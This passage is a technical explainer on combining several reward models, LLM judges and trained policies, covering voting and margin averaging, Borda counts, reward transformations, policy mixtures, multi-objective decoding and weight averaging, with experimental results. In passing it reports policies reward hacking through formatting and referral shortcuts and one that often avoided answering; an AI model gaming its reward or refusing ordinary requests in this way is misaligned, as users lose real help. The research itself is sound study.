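The cap on each model's influence protects against a single bad model. Suppose four models prefer A by a margin of 1, and a fifth prefers B by 10 because of formatting. The mean margin is −1.2, so B wins. The mean probability that A is better is still 58%, and A wins the vote by four to one. But the cap does harm if the fifth model prefers B by 10 because it alone detects a serious error in A.

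### When votes are enough

A vote discards the size of the margin, which doesn't matter if the size carries no information. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that a simple majority is the best rule when all voters are equally accurate. When their accuracies differ, the best rule weights each vote by the log-odds of the voter's accuracy a, log(a/(1 − a)), as *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) derives from Bayes' rule. For voters who are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first voter outweighs the other two together.

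This is close to adding margins, since a margin is also a log-odds. But a weighted voter has the same weight in every comparison, while a reward model's margin varies with the pair of responses. Adding margins uses more information if the margins are well calibrated, and weighted votes are safer if a model's confidence is a poor predictor of whether it is right.

Both rules are optimal only if the voters' errors are independent given the correct answer. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) considers this implausible for language-model judges, which share training text, architectures and prompt templates. It proves that majority voting can perform worse than the best possible rule when judges share causes of error or tend to agree.

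### Why no single reward reproduces the average probability

Averaging margins produces a new reward model, the one with the averaged scores. Averaging probabilities generally does not. In a Bradley–Terry model, two preference probabilities determine the third, as Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, use for their analysis:

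logit P(A over C) = logit P(A over B) + logit P(B over C).

In a Bradley–Terry model, the margin between A and C is the sum of the margins between A and B and between B and C, so the first two preference probabilities determine the third. If one reward model scores A 4 above B and B 4 above C, and another scores all three equally, their mean probabilities are 74% for A over B, 74% for B over C and 75% for A over C. A Bradley–Terry model with the first two probabilities would give A over C a probability of 89%.

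With three models, there may be no set of scores that reproduces even the direction of each averaged preference. Suppose one model ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and the third C over A over B, with a margin of 4 between neighbours in each ranking. The mean probabilities then favour A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a probability of 65%. No set of scores can produce all three preferences, because if A scores above B and B above C, A must also score above C. Averaging the rewards gives all three responses the same score.

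Developers who need a scalar reward can fit the closest Bradley–Terry model to the averaged probabilities. *Who can we trust?* (2026) shows that fitting one model to the probabilities from all judges at once gives the same result as averaging them first. In the example with two models, the fitted probabilities are 68%, 68% and 81%, compared with averages of 74%, 74% and 75%. The fit treats every judge's confidence as equally meaningful, which may give worse results when some judges are much noisier than others.

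The formula also shows why margins are unstable when a preference is nearly certain. Suppose A beats C with a probability of either 98.01% or 99.99%, and C beats B with a probability of only 2%. A's probability of beating B is then 50% in the first case and more than 95% in the second. Xu and Kankanhalli use this example to show how slightly different training runs can give very different predictions for a pair that was in neither run's training data. Averaging the first probability over the two runs would hardly change it, but the corresponding margins, 3.9 and 9.2, are far apart.

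### What one reward model learns from many people

Most developers pool all annotators' choices and train one reward model, which ranks responses by their Borda scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for choices that depend on information missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions.

They use the Borda count, which is a response's average probability of being preferred over the available responses. It ranks responses in the same order as the score. Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can assign any score to any response, with a small penalty on the squared scores to make the solution unique. The theorem assumes nothing about the form of people's utilities.

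The proof follows from setting the derivative of the loss to zero. Let p(a, b) be the share of choices that favour a over b, and û the fitted score. Then

Σ_b p(a, b) = Σ_b σ(û(a) − û(b)) + c·û(a),

where c is a positive constant from the penalty, and the comparison of a with itself adds one half to both sides. The left side is the Borda count times the number of responses. The right side rises with û(a), so a higher Borda count always goes with a higher fitted score.

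In practice, the pairs are rarely sampled uniformly. If developers draw both responses independently from a language model, the same derivation without the penalty gives a weighted Borda count, in which comparisons with more common responses count more. The fitted ranking of two responses can therefore depend on how often a third appears in the training data. In the earlier example with five people, three rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. With uniform sampling, B wins because everyone prefers it to C. If C appears less than half as often as A and B, A wins instead.

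Siththaranjan and colleagues also write the Borda count as an average of monotonically transformed utilities. They convert each person's utility for a response to its percentile among all the responses, then average the percentiles over people. If a person's utilities are roughly normally distributed, the percentile is an S-shaped function of utility, so very strong likes and dislikes count for less than they would in an average of the utilities.

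Their example is an assistant that advises students on college applications and could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2, but four in five choices favour responses that omit it, so the reward model learns to favour them too. Separate reward models for the two groups wouldn't necessarily fix this, since margins don't measure how much each group gains.

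The fitted reward ranks responses by average utility if each response's deviations from its average utility come independently from the same well-behaved distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, without such assumptions, no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

People can also benefit from misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. In the example with five people, if two of the three who prefer A falsely ranked B last, B would drop from seven Borda points to five and A would win with six.

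Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of pooling two objectives by training reward models on Anthropic's comparisons of assistant responses, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They then used each model to score pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick an assistant into producing harmful content. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the model trained on both. But the harmlessness model's accuracy in judging helpfulness was only 49.5%, about the same as chance, compared with 68.2% for the model trained on both.

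They also trained a model on the pooled data to output a distribution of scores for each response. Ranking by the mean score gave a jailbreak rate of 32.1%. Ranking by the lowest percentile cut the rate to 13.4%, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. The low percentile penalises responses that score well on one objective and badly on the other, even though the training data did not record which objective each annotator used.

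### Rewarding responses that are good on every property

When developers know the objectives, they can train a reward model for each and transform the rewards to suit the goal. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, aim to produce responses that people would call good. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of good responses is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·P(good|x, y). Raising the second factor to the power 1/β lets developers control how strongly to favour good responses.

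The optimal policy for a reward u is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(u/β), so the two match if u = log P(good|x, y). It remains to define "good". Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to some reference response with reward r_ref(x). The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of that as σ(r − r_ref), and so

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

Subtracting the reference reward cancels the arbitrary constant that each reward model adds to its rewards for a given prompt. Otherwise, the constant would determine which part of the curve a response falls on.

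The slope of u is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), the probability that the response is not good. Far below the reference, a small increase in reward raises u by almost the same amount, but at a 99% probability of being good it raises u by only one hundredth as much. Wang and colleagues compare two responses that beat the reference with probabilities of 99% and 99.9%. If the reference policy produces both equally often and β = 1, training on the raw reward makes the better one ten times as common as the other, while training on the transformed reward makes it only 1.01 times as common.

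When several properties matter, the goal is a response that is good on all of them. If the judgments are independent given the prompt and response, the probability that the response is good on every property is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm of this product is the sum of the transformed rewards, so adding them gives the right reward for the combined goal.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two responses and two properties. Response 1 beats its references with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9, and response 0 with 0.45 and 0.99. The table adds another response with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.7:

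| | Response 1 | Response 0 | Added response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw margins | 4.39 | 4.39 | 1.69 |
| Mean probability | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Probability of being good on both | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Responses 1 and 0 have the same total raw margin, because each response's two odds multiply to 81. The transformed rewards make response 1 about 1.8 times as likely as response 0 at β = 1, if the reference policy produces them equally often. The added response shows that combining transformed rewards differs from averaging probabilities. Response 0 has the higher mean probability, but the added response is more likely to be good on both properties.

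The independence assumption makes the method a poor fit for noisy copies of one reward model. Five identical copies would make the summed reward five times as large, which has the same effect as dividing β by five. The ranking can also depend on the choice of reference. With B as the reference, the margins of 5, −2 and −2 give A a 1.4% chance of being good according to all three models and B a 12.5% chance, since each model gives B even odds against itself. With A as the reference, A has a 12.5% chance and B has a 0.5% chance.

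Wang and colleagues therefore treat the reference as a setting to tune. For harmlessness alone, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they estimated the 85th percentile of the rewards the starting policy's responses would get on each prompt. A lower reference for one property makes its reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on the other.

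### Tests of the log-sigmoid transformation

Wang and colleagues trained two reward models, each with 220 million parameters, one on half of Anthropic's 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and the other on half of its 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. They used these models to train a small PaLM 2 policy for 20,000 steps at a range of KL penalties, and to select among up to 191 responses in best-of-n. The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw rewards. They tried helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best, which was 0.5 for best-of-n and 0.6 for reinforcement learning.

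A response won if a larger reward model scored it above the median of the starting policy's responses on both properties. The transformed rewards produced winning responses more often than the weighted sum did, both in best-of-n and at every KL distance in reinforcement learning. Close to the starting policy, where there is little reward hacking, the advantage probably comes from better balance between the properties. Further from it, the advantage became much larger because the win rate of the policy trained on raw rewards fell.

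With one property at a time, the transformed reward also did better than the raw reward at every KL distance, as judged by both the larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model. Policies trained on it relied less on two shortcuts, formatting helpful answers as lists and advising users to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because the reference is a constant for each prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero for every prompt did worse than the raw reward.

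However, the two-property test favoured the method. In best-of-n, the transformation used the median as its reference for both properties, so it directly targeted the criterion for winning. The larger reward model was also trained on the same preference dataset as the smaller ones, so it could share their errors.

### The Inada-inspired transformation

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, reach a similar shape from economics. The Inada conditions describe a person who gains a great deal from the first piece of bread and almost nothing from the thousandth. The transformation has a threshold τ, a penalty factor s and a curvature c:

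- above the threshold, ((r − τ + 1)^(1−c) − 1)/(1 − c), which becomes log(r − τ + 1) when c = 1
- at or below it, s·(r − τ).

A search over settings selected τ = 0, s = 2 and c = 1. With these settings, scores below zero count double and scores above zero grow only logarithmically. They would favour response 1 over response 0 by 2.7 to 1 if applied to both margins in Wang and colleagues' example.

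In their experiment, Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the harmlessness reward and added it to the raw helpfulness reward. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy on this sum and compared it with one trained on the sum of the raw rewards, using a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model as the judge. Excluding ties, the policy trained with the transformed reward won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons. However, most harmlessness comparisons were ties. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the 75% to 61%, which implies about 56% ties, 33% wins and 11% losses.

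The penalty factor seems to matter more than the curvature. Without the extra penalty, helpfulness fell sharply because the policy often avoided answering. Making the upper part a straight line slightly lowered harmlessness and slightly raised helpfulness. The baseline gave both raw rewards equal weight, so the experiment doesn't show whether giving harmlessness more weight would have worked just as well. The threshold of zero is also hard to interpret for a Bradley–Terry model because its zero point is arbitrary for each prompt.

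### Leaving conflicts unresolved

The transformations so far all produce a number that ranks every pair of responses. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) leaves some pairs unranked in tasks with several pass-or-fail checks. It treats one response as better only if that response passes every check the other passes and at least one more. If each response passes a check that the other fails, the method leaves their order open. Training increases the total probability of all rankings consistent with the known comparisons.

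They first tested this on a small policy that fills in a program for FizzBuzz, a children's counting game, with 60 inputs as separate checks. Their method reached a 90% chance of producing a fully correct program after about 100,000 sampled programs, in all five runs of each of three versions of the task. Rewarding the share of checks passed succeeded in three, three and one of the five runs, even with 512,000 programs. Rewarding only fully correct programs never worked, because the policy sampled none to learn from.

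One version shows how an average can hide a failure. The only input up to 60 that is divisible by both 3 and 11 is 33. After about 154,000 programs, policies trained on the share of checks passed were passing 98% of checks on average, but had only a 0.03% chance of handling 33 correctly. Policies trained on the partial rankings had a 99% chance.

### Judges that answer in tokens

When a judge answers Yes or No, its token probabilities show how close the decision was. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that a single sampled verdict reduces this information to one bit.

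Suppose three judges give Yes probabilities of 90%, 40% and 40%. Averaging their log-odds gives 61%, averaging the probabilities gives 57%, and counting each judge's more likely verdict gives one vote in three for Yes. Sampling one verdict from each judge and averaging the results also gives 57% in expectation, but with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. More samples per judge reduce this variation, so averaging many sampled verdicts can replace averaging the probabilities when a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities.

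Taking a majority vote over repeated samples from one judge, by contrast, pushes the result towards the judge's more likely verdict, whether or not it is right. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on criteria for coding tasks. On the 80.2% of criteria where single verdicts were usually right, a majority of seven was right 99.6% of the time. On the rest, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine. The zero is partly an artefact, since the researchers used the same nine runs to sort the criteria into these groups, but accuracy had already fallen to 4.4% with five votes.

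A judge's grade for a response can be either its most likely grade or its expected grade. Suppose a judge gives each of two responses a 60% chance of grade 4, with the remaining 40% on grade 5 for the first and grade 3 for the second. The most likely grades tie at 4, while the expected grades are 4.4 and 3.6. Using the most likely grade loses this information, which *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies as a main reason why judges' grades conflict with their direct comparisons. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, the mean judgment was more accurate than the most likely one in 92 of 120 settings. Ties explained most of the gap when the judges graded responses separately.

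The same experiments show that voting too early lowers accuracy. Judges often favour the response shown first, so researchers run each comparison in both orders. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, taking a verdict in each order and then combining the verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders before taking a verdict raised it to 73.1%. Conflicting verdicts cancel out, but the probabilities still show which preference was stronger.

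Averaging log-probabilities across judges can work even better than averaging probabilities, if no judge is too inaccurate. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods using six judges of 7 to 12 billion parameters and otherwise identical training. Averaging log-probabilities raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.383 to 0.407 with one way of weighting the judges, and from 0.362 to 0.375 with another.

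Liu and colleagues also derive how extreme one judge's probabilities must be to override the others. Suppose five good judges each give the correct grade 60% and a wrong grade 30%. Under log-probability averaging, a sixth judge can reverse the result by favouring the wrong grade by more than 2⁵ = 32 to 1, for instance by giving it 66% and the correct grade 2%. Under plain averaging, the correct grade would still lead by 50% to 36%. Something similar happened on a translation task graded from 1 to 5. The equally weighted average of all six judges' log-probabilities correlated at only 0.002 with human scores, while the best single judge reached 0.141 and a smaller pool chosen on validation data reached 0.147.

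Shared errors limit all these rules. The six judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.78. If the judges were equally accurate, averaging all six would reduce error variance only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent judges.

Token probabilities can also improve training. *Judging the Judges* trained policies on grades from DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini, excluding responses on which the two strongly disagreed. Averaging whole-number grades gave a HealthBench score of 0.295, while averaging expected grades weighted by confidence gave 0.364. The two methods differ in both grades and weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of expected grades. Without the exclusions, the confidence-weighted version scored 0.330, slightly below training on either judge alone.

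The advantage of probabilities over verdicts shrinks when judges reason in writing before they answer. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, written reasoning cut the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's grade distribution on RewardBench from 10.3% to 3.9% of the grading scale. With Llama-3.1-8B, removing the reasoning raised the accuracy of the expected grade from 72.7% to 79.3%, but that of the most likely grade only from 69.6% to 72.2%. If reasoning pushes every judge's probability close to 0 or 1, averaging probabilities becomes nearly the same as counting votes. Averaging log-odds still differs from counting votes, because a judge that gives a probability of 99.99% counts about twice as much as one that gives 99%.

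## Averaging the policies that the reward models induce

Developers with several reward models can also train one policy on each and combine the policies afterwards. This lets them choose the weights after training, whereas training on a weighted sum of rewards fixes the weights in advance. A user who wants more helpfulness and less humour can then change the mixture without another training run.

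Under idealised assumptions, one kind of mixture gives exactly the policy that training on the combined reward would have given.

### The geometric mixture and the mean reward

Suppose the policies π_1, …, π_M are the exact optima for M reward models, with the same reference policy and the same β, and the weights w_i are positive and sum to one. Each policy has the closed form π_i = π_ref · exp(r_i/β) / Z_i. Raising each policy to the power w_i and multiplying the results gives

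∏ π_i^(w_i) = π_ref · exp(Σ w_i r_i / β) / ∏ Z_i^(w_i).

The rewards now appear only as their weighted mean, r̄ = Σ w_i r_i, and the denominator doesn't depend on the response, so renormalising the right side gives the closed form for r̄. The geometric mixture of the policies is therefore the optimal policy for the weighted mean reward.

This result depends on the policies sharing both a penalty and a reference policy. If each policy had its own penalty β_i, the exponent would be Σ w_i r_i/β_i, so the reward of a policy trained with half the usual penalty would get twice the weight. If the reference policies differed, their geometric mixture would replace π_ref. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that the geometric mixture of several reference models also serves as the reference when one policy is trained on one reward with a penalty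 on its average KL divergence from those models.

The weights don't have to sum to one. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) gives the general mixture as π_ref^(1 − Σ w_i) · ∏ π_i^(w_i), which is optimal for the reward Σ w_i r_i. In the worked example, where three reward models prefer A to B by 5, −2 and −2, giving each policy a weight of 1 adds the margins instead of averaging them, so the mixture produces A 73% of the time at β = 1.

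### The normaliser as a Jensen gap

Let S be the sum of ∏ π_i^(w_i) over all responses, the number by which renormalising divides. Summing both sides of the equation above gives S = Z(r̄) / ∏ Z_i^(w_i), where Z(r̄) is the normalising constant for the mean reward, and so

−log S = Σ w_i log Z_i − log Z(r̄).

−log S is the Jensen gap of the log-partition function, log Z = log E_ref[exp(r/β)]. It is never negative because log Z is a convex function of the responses' rewards. This function is linear only in the direction that adds the same constant to every response's reward. The gap is therefore zero only if, for each prompt, the reward models differ by at most a constant, in which case all the policies are identical.

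In the worked example, if B's reward is zero in every model and the reference policy produces A and B equally often, the three log-partition values at β = 1 are 4.31, −0.57 and −0.57, with a mean of 1.06. The value for the mean reward is 0.18, so the gap is 0.88 nats (units of natural logarithm). Before renormalisation, the mixture's probabilities sum to 0.41.

The highest value that the training objective can reach on reward i is β log Z_i. The gap multiplied by β is therefore how much higher the average objective would be if each reward model had its own policy instead of sharing one. This difference is 0.88 points of reward at β = 1 and 1.33 at β = 0.1.

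### Picking one policy at random

An arithmetic mixture needs no renormalising. To sample from it, pick policy i with probability w_i and let that policy write the whole response.

The geometric mixture is the optimal policy for the mean reward. By the proof of the closed form, any other policy scores lower on the objective by β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy, so the arithmetic mixture scores lower by β · KL(arithmetic ‖ geometric). In the worked example at β = 1, the geometric mixture scores 0.180 and the arithmetic mixture, which picks one of the three policies at random, scores 0.121. This is lower than the 0.167 that the untrained reference policy scores on the same objective.

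The arithmetic mixture is optimal for a different goal. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, studied auctions in which advertisers bid to influence a jointly written advertisement, each through its own language model. With the bids as weights, they proved which average divergence each mixture minimises over all possible policies q:

| Mixture | Minimises | Equivalent to |
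|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Σ w_i KL(π_i ‖ q) | Training one model on the policies' pooled text |
| Geometric | Σ w_i KL(q ‖ π_i) | Reinforcement learning on the averaged rewards |

KL(π_i ‖ q) is large when q rarely produces responses that policy i often produces, so the arithmetic mixture covers the common responses of every policy. With equal weights, this divergence is at most log M for each member, because the mixture gives every response at least 1/M of the probability that the member gives it. KL(q ‖ π_i) has no upper limit and is large when q often produces responses that policy i almost never does, so the geometric mixture rarely produces a response that any one policy almost never produces. The analysis of multiple reference models shows that the geometric mixture's average divergence from the members is exactly −log S, which is 0.88 nats in the example.

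Dütting and colleagues found a drawback of the geometric mixture for auctions: a higher bid can move the output away from what the bidder wants. This happens in the earlier example, where the first policy gave responses A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 28% and 2%, and the second gave them 2%, 30% and 68%. Raising the first policy's weight from zero to one half raises B's probability from 30% to 55%, although the first policy gives B only 28%. The arithmetic mixture can't do this, since its probabilities always lie between those of its members.

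The geometric mixture also depends on small probabilities that training may not get right. In the worked example, the first policy should produce B 0.67% of the time. If imperfect training left that figure at 2%, the geometric mixture would produce A 49% of the time instead of 58%, while the arithmetic mixture would still produce A about 41% of the time.

### Whole responses and single tokens

The identity applies to the probabilities of whole responses, and renormalising those would require summing over every possible response. In practice, developers mix the policies' next-token probabilities, renormalise, pick a token and repeat, which gives only an approximation.

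Suppose two equally weighted policies both start a response with X or Y, each half of the time. After X, they continue identically. After Y, the first policy continues with "a" 90% of the time and "b" 10%, and the second does the reverse. Token-level mixing starts with X half of the time, because the policies agree about the first token. Before renormalising, the whole-response mixture gives the response starting with X a weight of 0.5 and each response starting with Y a weight of √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15. After renormalising, X has a probability of 62.5%. The whole-response mixture favours X because the policies disagree about what follows Y, whereas that disagreement doesn't affect the first token in token-level mixing.

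Hamidieh and colleagues give the exact relation. If S_t is the sum before renormalising at step t, then

whole-response probability = token-level probability × ∏ S_t / S.

Each S_t is at most one and is smallest where the policies disagree most about the next token, so token-level mixing produces too many responses that pass through those points.

They used this relation to reweight sampled responses and measure the difference. With mixtures of two to eight policies and responses of up to 96 tokens, the KL divergence from the token-level to the whole-response mixture was between 0.6 and 2.7 nats, but reweighting changed the average combined reward by at most 0.03 standard deviations. In all six settings, the token-level mixture was also closer than the whole-response mixture to a policy trained on the combined reward, so the approximation did no visible harm on these tasks. The estimate is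 rough for the larger mixtures, where the 64 samples per prompt were equivalent to as few as seven equally weighted ones. Disagreements can also accumulate more in long responses.

Arithmetic mixtures also behave differently when applied to tokens rather than whole responses. A whole-response mixture samples each response entirely from one policy. Sampling from the same mixture one token at a time would require increasing the weight of whichever policy gave the text so far a higher probability. With fixed weights, token-level mixing can switch policies in the middle of a phrase. When Dütting and colleagues mixed a model advertising the fictitious "Gamma Hotel" with one advertising "Beta Resort", the arithmetic rule produced advertisements for a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel".

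Switching was useful when the products went together. With an airline and a resort, the arithmetic rule produced an advertisement for both whenever the airline's weight was between 0.4 and 0.75. The geometric rule did so only at 0.45 and 0.5. Each setting produced one advertisement, so these ranges are only illustrative.

### Multi-objective decoding

The best-known use of the geometric identity is multi-objective decoding (MOD), described in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024). MOD runs all the policies on the text so far, averages their log-probabilities for each possible next token using the user's weights, and chooses the token with the highest average. The policies must share a token vocabulary, but they can differ in size and architecture.

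MOD always picks the highest-scoring next token, so it searches for a single best response instead of sampling from the mixture. The optimality theorem applies to that best response, which is the one the reference policy is most likely to produce among all responses whose combined reward reaches a certain threshold. MOD may miss it because it chooses one token at a time.

Shi and colleagues also prove that some penalty for leaving the reference policy is essential. Suppose one reward model gives response 1 a score of 1 and response 2 a score of −1, and the other does the opposite. Both models give response 3 a score of ½ and response 4 a score of 0, so response 3 has the best average. Without a penalty, one optimal policy produces only response 1 and the other produces only response 2. The policies would be the same if responses 3 and 4 swapped scores, so no method that uses only the policies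 can tell which of them is the good compromise. With a KL penalty, response 3 would have a higher probability than response 4 in both policies, and the geometric mixture would favour response 3.

The guarantee weakens when the policies are only approximately optimal. Shi and colleagues show that if each policy's log-probabilities are within L of the ideal ones for every response, and the reference policy's KL divergence to each policy is at most C, the mixture falls short of the best possible performance by at most 2·e^C·L. This bound can be very loose because errors add up over the tokens of a response. Errors of 0.01 per token, all in the same direction, make L equal to 2 after 200 tokens.

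Hamidieh and colleagues prove a bound without the exponential factor. The policies' log-probabilities, relative to the reference, imply a combined reward. If this reward differs from the intended one by at most ε for every response, apart from a constant for each prompt, the whole-response mixture has a KL divergence of at most ε²/(2β²) from the ideal policy. Checking the difference on a sample of responses does not guarantee this bound, because the sample could miss a rare response that exploits the intended reward.

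In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policies with PPO, one on each reward model. They compared MOD with averaging the policies' weights and with training a new policy on each weighted sum of rewards. On Reddit summaries, MOD generally gave better combinations of quality and faithfulness than either alternative. On the assistant task, MOD did better than weight averaging on every pair of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and its overall reward was 12.8% higher when all three had equal weight. Training on the combined reward balanced harmlessness and humour better than MOD did.

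The comparison is incomplete because it relied on reward model scores and had no KL divergence for MOD, which doesn't sample. A method can score higher just by moving further from the reference policy, where overoptimisation is more likely. Shi and colleagues offered example responses as evidence that MOD did not move too far.

They also combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter assistants trained on different preference data, a combination outside the theory's assumptions. With weights of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, the mixture scored 45.1 on a coding test and 44 on school mathematics, while the coding model alone scored 41.7 and 33. With equal weights, the mixture's coding score fell to 22.0, lower than that of any of the three models. Being able to choose the weights late is useful here because trying another set requires no training.

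### Averaging policy weights: rewarded soups

MOD runs every policy for every token. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by averaging the policies' weights. It fine-tunes one policy per reward from the same starting model, then uses the weights Σ λ_i θ_i, where θ_i are the weights of policy i. Users can set λ to match their own preferences or choose it by testing several values. Rame later applied weight averaging to reward models in WARM.

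The method relies on two hypotheses. The first, which extends linear mode connectivity to several rewards, is that the averaged network scores at least as high on each reward as the weighted average of the separate policies' scores. The second is that no network the same training could produce scores higher than an averaged network on one reward without scoring lower on another. If the second holds, each weighted sum of the rewards has an optimal λ, though it may not equal the weights in the sum.

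Rame and colleagues prove that both hypotheses hold approximately when the rewards are quadratic functions of the network's weights and curve along the same axes. This case also shows why λ can differ from the reward weights. Suppose the network has a single weight θ and the rewards are −4(θ − θ_1)² and −(θ − θ_2)². Their sum is highest at 0.8·θ_1 + 0.2·θ_2, so λ should be 0.8 for the first policy when the two rewards have equal weight. In a network with many weights, the best proportion may differ from one direction to another, and then no single λ reaches the optimum.

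Shi and colleagues prove that, under the usual KL penalty, no average of the policies' weights gives the optimal policy for some networks and rewards. They also point out that reversing the signs of two matrices in an attention layer leaves a policy's behaviour unchanged but can ruin its average with other policies. As with reward models, weight averaging is exact if the policies differ only in a final linear layer. Averaging the weights then averages the policies' logits, which is token-level geometric mixing.

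Rewarded soups worked well despite this. Rame and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policies with PPO on pairs of reward models for summarising, answering questions, writing film reviews and acting as an assistant. The averaged policies scored above the straight line between the separate policies' scores, as the first hypothesis requires, and came close to policies trained on weighted sums of the rewards. One measure of the remaining gap is the area between the achieved scores and an ideal point, where lower is better. On news summaries, the area was 0.367 for averaged weights and 0.340 for training on the sums. On Reddit summaries, averaging was slightly better, with 1.176 against 1.186. Averaging needed only two training runs, whereas training on the sums needs one for every trade-off.

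Averaging the predictions worked better than averaging the weights in their image-captioning experiment, though it doubled the computation needed to run the model. This result and those for MOD contrast with the WARM experiments, where averaging reward models' weights often worked slightly better than averaging their rewards. The difference may arise because averaging weights suppresses features that few of the models learned. This helps when the models are noisy copies of one another and those features are mistakes, but when policies are trained on different rewards, the features include the skills that each policy was meant to contribute.

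Weight averaging also fails sooner than MOD when users extrapolate. Shi and colleagues tried weights such as 5 and −4 on two policies. The negative weight moves the result away from the second policy's objective, which was safety, so MOD's text became steadily more harmful, but it stayed coherent. In their example, the weight-averaged policy repeated a single word.

### Comparing mixtures with trained policies

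These experiments mostly measure which method gets more reward. The identity makes the stronger prediction that the mixture should behave like a policy trained on the combined reward. Hamidieh and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by training such a policy for each of several combined rewards and comparing it with the mixture.

Most of their policies used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with LoRA adapters. They trained one group using 20 simple rules that score text for properties such as formality, readability or varied vocabulary. They trained this group twice, once with GRPO and once with DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of responses without sampling new ones. They trained other groups with PPO, using neural reward models. Each combined reward mixed between 2 and 16 of the original rewards.

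With neural reward models, the typical mixture achieved between 78% and 108% of the trained policy's gain in reward. With the text rules, it achieved 83% to 100%, but only after a correction for strength.

The correction was necessary because GRPO and DPO discard the reward's scale. Averaging several weakly related rewards gives a reward that varies less than the originals, so the identity predicts a policy closer to the reference. But GRPO rescales the combined reward, so the trained policy moves about as far from the reference as any of the separate ones. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore multiplied the mixture's log-probability changes by a factor estimated from how much the separate changes cancelled out. The factor was 1.3, 1.6 and 2.0 for three of the combined rewards, which had two, four and eight components respectively. If the changes were unrelated and equally large, the factor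 for k equally weighted policies would be √k.

Reward is a weak test, because very different policies can earn the same amount. They therefore also measured the KL divergence from the trained policy to the mixture and divided it by the divergence from the trained policy to the reference. A ratio of zero is a perfect match, and a ratio above one means that the untrained reference policy is closer:

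| Training of the separate policies | Combined rewards | Median ratio | Mixture closer than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text rules, GRPO | 32 | 0.24 | 32 |
| Text rules, DPO | 32 | 1.05 | 13 |
| Four reward models, PPO | 8 | 0.29 | 8 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, PPO | 3 | 0.58 | 3 |

For GRPO and PPO, mixing reproduced much of the effect of training on the combined reward. For DPO, it reproduced the reward but not the policy. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to offline training. A plausible explanation is that DPO's fixed pairs constrain only the relative probabilities of the responses in them, so separate runs may change the rest of the distribution in unrelated ways.

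The mixtures also predicted the trade-offs that training makes between behaviours. For policies rewarded for correct and short solutions to mathematics problems, the mixture's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's, and its average length was within 15 tokens. The best single policy could be off by 10 points or 88 tokens. On tool use, the match was worse when the combined reward gave brevity a large extra weight, with the mixture reasoning more briefly than the trained policy.

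Hamidieh and colleagues compared their mixture with best-of-n, the separate policy with the largest weight and other mixing rules, but not with weight averaging. Their results therefore don't show whether rewarded soups would have matched the trained policies as well. With GRPO and the text rules, the policy with the largest weight came about as close to the trained policy's reward as the mixture did, so in that setting the main evidence for mixing is the divergences. The mixture's error can also be compared with the difference between training runs that use different random seeds. On the nine combined rewards for which they retrained with GRPO, the second run and the mixture had the same median reward error, but the second run was closer on six.

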